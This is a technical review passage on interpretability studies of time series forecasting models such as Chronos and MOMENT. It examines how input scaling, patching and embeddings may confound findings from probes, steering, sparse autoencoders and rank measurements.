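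A measurement at layer 0 that keeps the positions separate would test this explanation. The study's plots include a "layer 00", which may be the embedding, but Pandey and colleagues don't define it. They also report no results for an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the early readability comes from training.

Another test was whether concepts combine by addition. In most layers, the sum of the embeddings for two series had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the embedding of the combined series. Embeddings tend to share a dominant direction, which could explain the high similarity, so the result needs to be compared with mismatched combinations.

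The pair that fitted worst by distance combined a sum of sine waves with a level shift, and scaling may be partly responsible. Suppose a sine wave has a standard deviation of 1 and the series gains a step of 8 halfway through. Chronos then divides the series by a much larger number, which shrinks the wave to about a fifth of the size it would have in a series of its own. This shrinkage alone would change the wave's embedding.

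### Lines and waves in MOMENT

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for the layers and patches where MOMENT separates simple patterns. They recorded activations after each block, so they didn't measure layer 0, and their methods don't include an untrained network. They found no specific location where the model distinguished different amplitudes, and suggested that this might be because its input is normalized.

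Normalization may also explain some of Wiliński and colleagues' positive findings, although they don't suggest this. They list levels from −30 to 30 for constant series. Rising lines start in the same range and have slopes from 0.5 to 1. The plain sine waves all have an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128, and the formulas include no noise.

If MOMENT standardizes each series, every constant series becomes all zeros, every rising line becomes the same line, and every plain sine wave becomes the same wave. Each class then contains only one distinct input, so almost any network with random weights would separate the classes perfectly. Some of the study's example series have other periods and amplitudes, so the actual tests may have been harder.

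Wiliński and colleagues also report that the first and last patches are enough to distinguish rising from falling trends. Those patches are also enough in the standardized series themselves, because a long rising line runs from −1.73 to 1.73 and a falling one from 1.73 to −1.73. The two lines differ most at the ends and cross in the middle.

#### Turning a constant into a wave

The study's other experiments use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. Wiliński and colleagues took the median activations for sine waves and subtracted those for constant series. They added this difference at every layer and position while the model processed a constant series, and the output became periodic. Steering at a single position didn't have the intended effect.

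This is good evidence that the activations influence the output, but weaker evidence that MOMENT has a general representation of periodicity. If each class is a single input, adding the full difference at one layer replaces the constant's activations with the sine wave's. The later blocks would then produce the output for a sine wave, whatever their weights. Adding the difference at every layer overshoots the sine wave's activations, so success isn't guaranteed, but the differences are still computed from one particular wave.

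Real heartbeats are a better test because they differ in shape even after normalization. Wiliński and colleagues steered 30 heartbeats that a classifier using MOMENT had correctly labelled normal, and the classifier then labelled all 30 abnormal.

They also found, using CKA, that early layers have similar geometry in Chronos models of different sizes. Because those models receive the same scaled and binned series, the corrected version of CKA would better measure how much similarity the networks add. The study's evidence on pruning includes forecasting performance as well as CKA. After fine-tuning, a version of MOMENT without its redundant layers forecast about as well as the full model.

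### Sparse autoencoders in Chronos

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, has a recognizable meaning. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained six sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, which has 24 encoder and 24 decoder blocks. Three used activations from early, middle and final encoder blocks, and three used decoder activations. Each had 8,192 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. None used activations from layer 0, and Mishra reports no results for an untrained network.

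Mishra labelled features by correlating their activity with known properties of artificial series. The middle encoder block had 1,024 features for upward level shifts and only 45 for seasonality, while the final block had 1,439 for seasonality. Removing single features harmed forecasts most when they came from the middle block. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes more than on recognizing periodic patterns.

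Scaling preserves level shifts, so the network could detect them. But a feature labelled as detecting level shifts might respond only to high values. Chronos turns a step from 2 to 6 into one from 0.5 to 1.5, so a feature that responds to any bin above 1 would be inactive before the step and active after it. The embedding table already gives low and high bins different vectors, so such a feature in later layers could come from layer 0. Training another autoencoder on the embeddings would help test this. Similarly, features labelled "high volatility" can reflect only how volatile one part of a series is compared with the rest, or some cue that accompanies volatility.

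#### The 392 ablations

To test whether the network uses the features, Mishra ran 392 experiments, removing one feature in each. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations without that feature, and the rebuilt activations replaced the originals in the network. The error of the probabilistic forecasts rose in every experiment, which Mishra takes as evidence that every tested feature matters.

An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so replacing them can raise the error even with every feature present. The results at the final encoder block seem to show this effect. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58. A run with the rebuilt activations and no features removed would show how much of the 2.37 comes from the rebuilding.

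The middle block gives better evidence. Its median increase was 1.26 and its largest was 38.61, so a fixed reconstruction error can't explain all of the increases. The network probably depends on some of those features, but the increases don't show what the features represent or whether they were already present at layer 0.

### Frequency, phase and the response of forecasts

More recent work systematically varies the properties of a series and inspects the hidden states. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) gave the "tiny" version of Chronos-Bolt sine waves with 2 to 250 cycles per 512 values, in many phases. They kept the amplitude fixed for their probes, though varying it would have added nothing because Chronos-Bolt standardizes each series. They found that the decoder's layers preserve information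 about frequency, but they did not probe layer 0.

Pagani and colleagues associate some of the weaker results with waves whose cycles synchronize with the patches. For example, a history of 512 values makes 32 patches of 16. A wave with 32 cycles completes exactly one cycle in each patch, so all the patches are identical, and so are their vectors at layer 0. A wave with 64 cycles completes two in each patch, so its patches are also identical to one another. The network can't distinguish these frequencies by comparing one patch with the next, so it has to rely on the shape inside a patch.

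In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared what probes can read from nine models, including Chronos-2, with what the models' forecasts do. They studied properties such as slope, frequency and the correlation between successive values. For each property, they divided the probe's correlation with the true value by the correlation achieved by a reference estimator, which was given the kind of series and its other parameters. This ratio exceeded 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations of model and property.

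They then generated pairs of histories that differed in one property but shared the same random noise, and measured how much of the expected change appeared in the forecast. A score of 1 means all of it appeared, and 0 means none did. The median score was only 0.46, and three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a property correctly.

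#### Responses that bypass the hidden states

Yang and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the change in the hidden state that would produce the correct forecast with the change that actually occurs when the input property changes. These two changes often point in different directions.

Scaling could cause some of this mismatch even in a model that forecasts perfectly. If one noise-free trend is twice as steep as another, both produce the same activations after scaling, as with RevIN. The software then restores the original scale at the output, which makes the forecast for the steeper trend twice as steep, so the hidden state does not need to change for the forecast to be correct.

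Suppose a researcher keeps the first trend's mean and standard deviation and looks for a change in the hidden state that would produce the second forecast. She will need a large change, but the actual change is zero, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest a failure. Noise makes this mismatch smaller, because the standardized trends then differ. To separate the effect of the hidden state from that of rescaling, she could compare the forecasts before the software restores their scale. The low median response of 0.46 is harder to explain by rescaling, because it concerns the finished forecasts.

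### Geometry that comes from patches and bins

Two studies by researchers at Amazon and Cornell University trace geometry at layer 0 directly to the design of the front end. The later one, *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2026), measures numerical rank, the number of directions a model's embeddings use to an appreciable extent. This rank is much lower in time series models than in a language model.

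Chronos-Bolt turns 16 values into a vector of 768 entries. If the function that does this is smooth, the vectors stay close to a small set of directions, even with random weights. For a set of patches $X$ with $k$ values each, Yu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the patch network:

$$\Phi(X) = W_3X + W_2\,\omega(W_1X)$$

The first term can use at most $k$ directions. In the second, the activation function $\omega$ never makes a value larger in magnitude, which limits the term's total size. At most $k/\varepsilon^2$ directions can then exceed a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a reference size set by the weights and the input. Together, the two terms allow at most

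$$(1+\varepsilon^{-2})\,k$$

such directions. With patches of 16 values and a threshold of one half, that is 80 out of 768. With a threshold of one tenth, the formula gives 1,616, which is no restriction at all. The theorem therefore helps to explain why a few directions dominate, but not why the remaining ones would be negligible.

Low dimensionality at layer 0 is therefore weak evidence of learning in Chronos-Bolt, but better evidence in Chronos, because its embedding table starts out random. Yu and colleagues plot the trained table and find a clear low-dimensional structure, which must have come from training.

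They also find that the rank grows with depth, which they call the "flow-of-ranks". Even when the input to Chronos is a row of zeros, the activations use more directions in later blocks. Their analysis shows how attention can cause this growth by mixing vectors nonlinearly, and how more heads allow faster growth. A rise in dimension with depth could therefore come from the architecture rather than from increasingly rich concepts. Measuring the rank in an untrained copy would show how much growth occurs without training.

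The difference between time series and text persists in the trained weights. Yu and colleagues compressed the attention matrices of Chronos to about 24% of their original size, and the model's average forecast errors rose by 1% to 5%. The same compression raised a T5 language model's log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 65%.

#### Patch size, bins and outliers

The earlier study, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025), proves that a patch network with random weights and a suitable constant term can place slow and fast patterns in nearly perpendicular directions. A layer 0 plot that separates them is therefore not enough to show that training taught the model about frequency. Training does seem to affect what happens next, since the trained model's attention weights align mainly with the slow patterns.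 Chronos-Bolt also forecasts fast patterns much worse with patches of 16 values than with patches of one value.

That second version also allowed a fairer comparison with Chronos, which has one value per token. Chronos-Bolt's continuous embedding kept nearby numbers close together, while Chronos's trained table exaggerated small differences. Consistent with this, Chronos was better at forecasting small fluctuations on top of a large pattern.

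In another test, Yu and colleagues added outliers to a sine wave. Large outliers made Chronos-Bolt's forecasts progressively worse. They attribute this to the model's embedding, which turns large numbers into long vectors that dominate the others.

The fixed scaling probably also contributes. Consider a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and 512 values, one of which is changed to 100. Chronos-Bolt divides by the standard deviation, which rises from 0.71 to about 4.5, so the rest of the wave shrinks to less than a sixth of its usual size before it reaches the embedding. Chronos divides by the mean absolute value, which rises only from 0.64 to about 0.83, so the wave keeps about three quarters of its size. Chronos-2 compresses the outlier with an inverse hyperbolic sine, but only after dividing by the inflated standard deviation, so the rest of the wave stays small.
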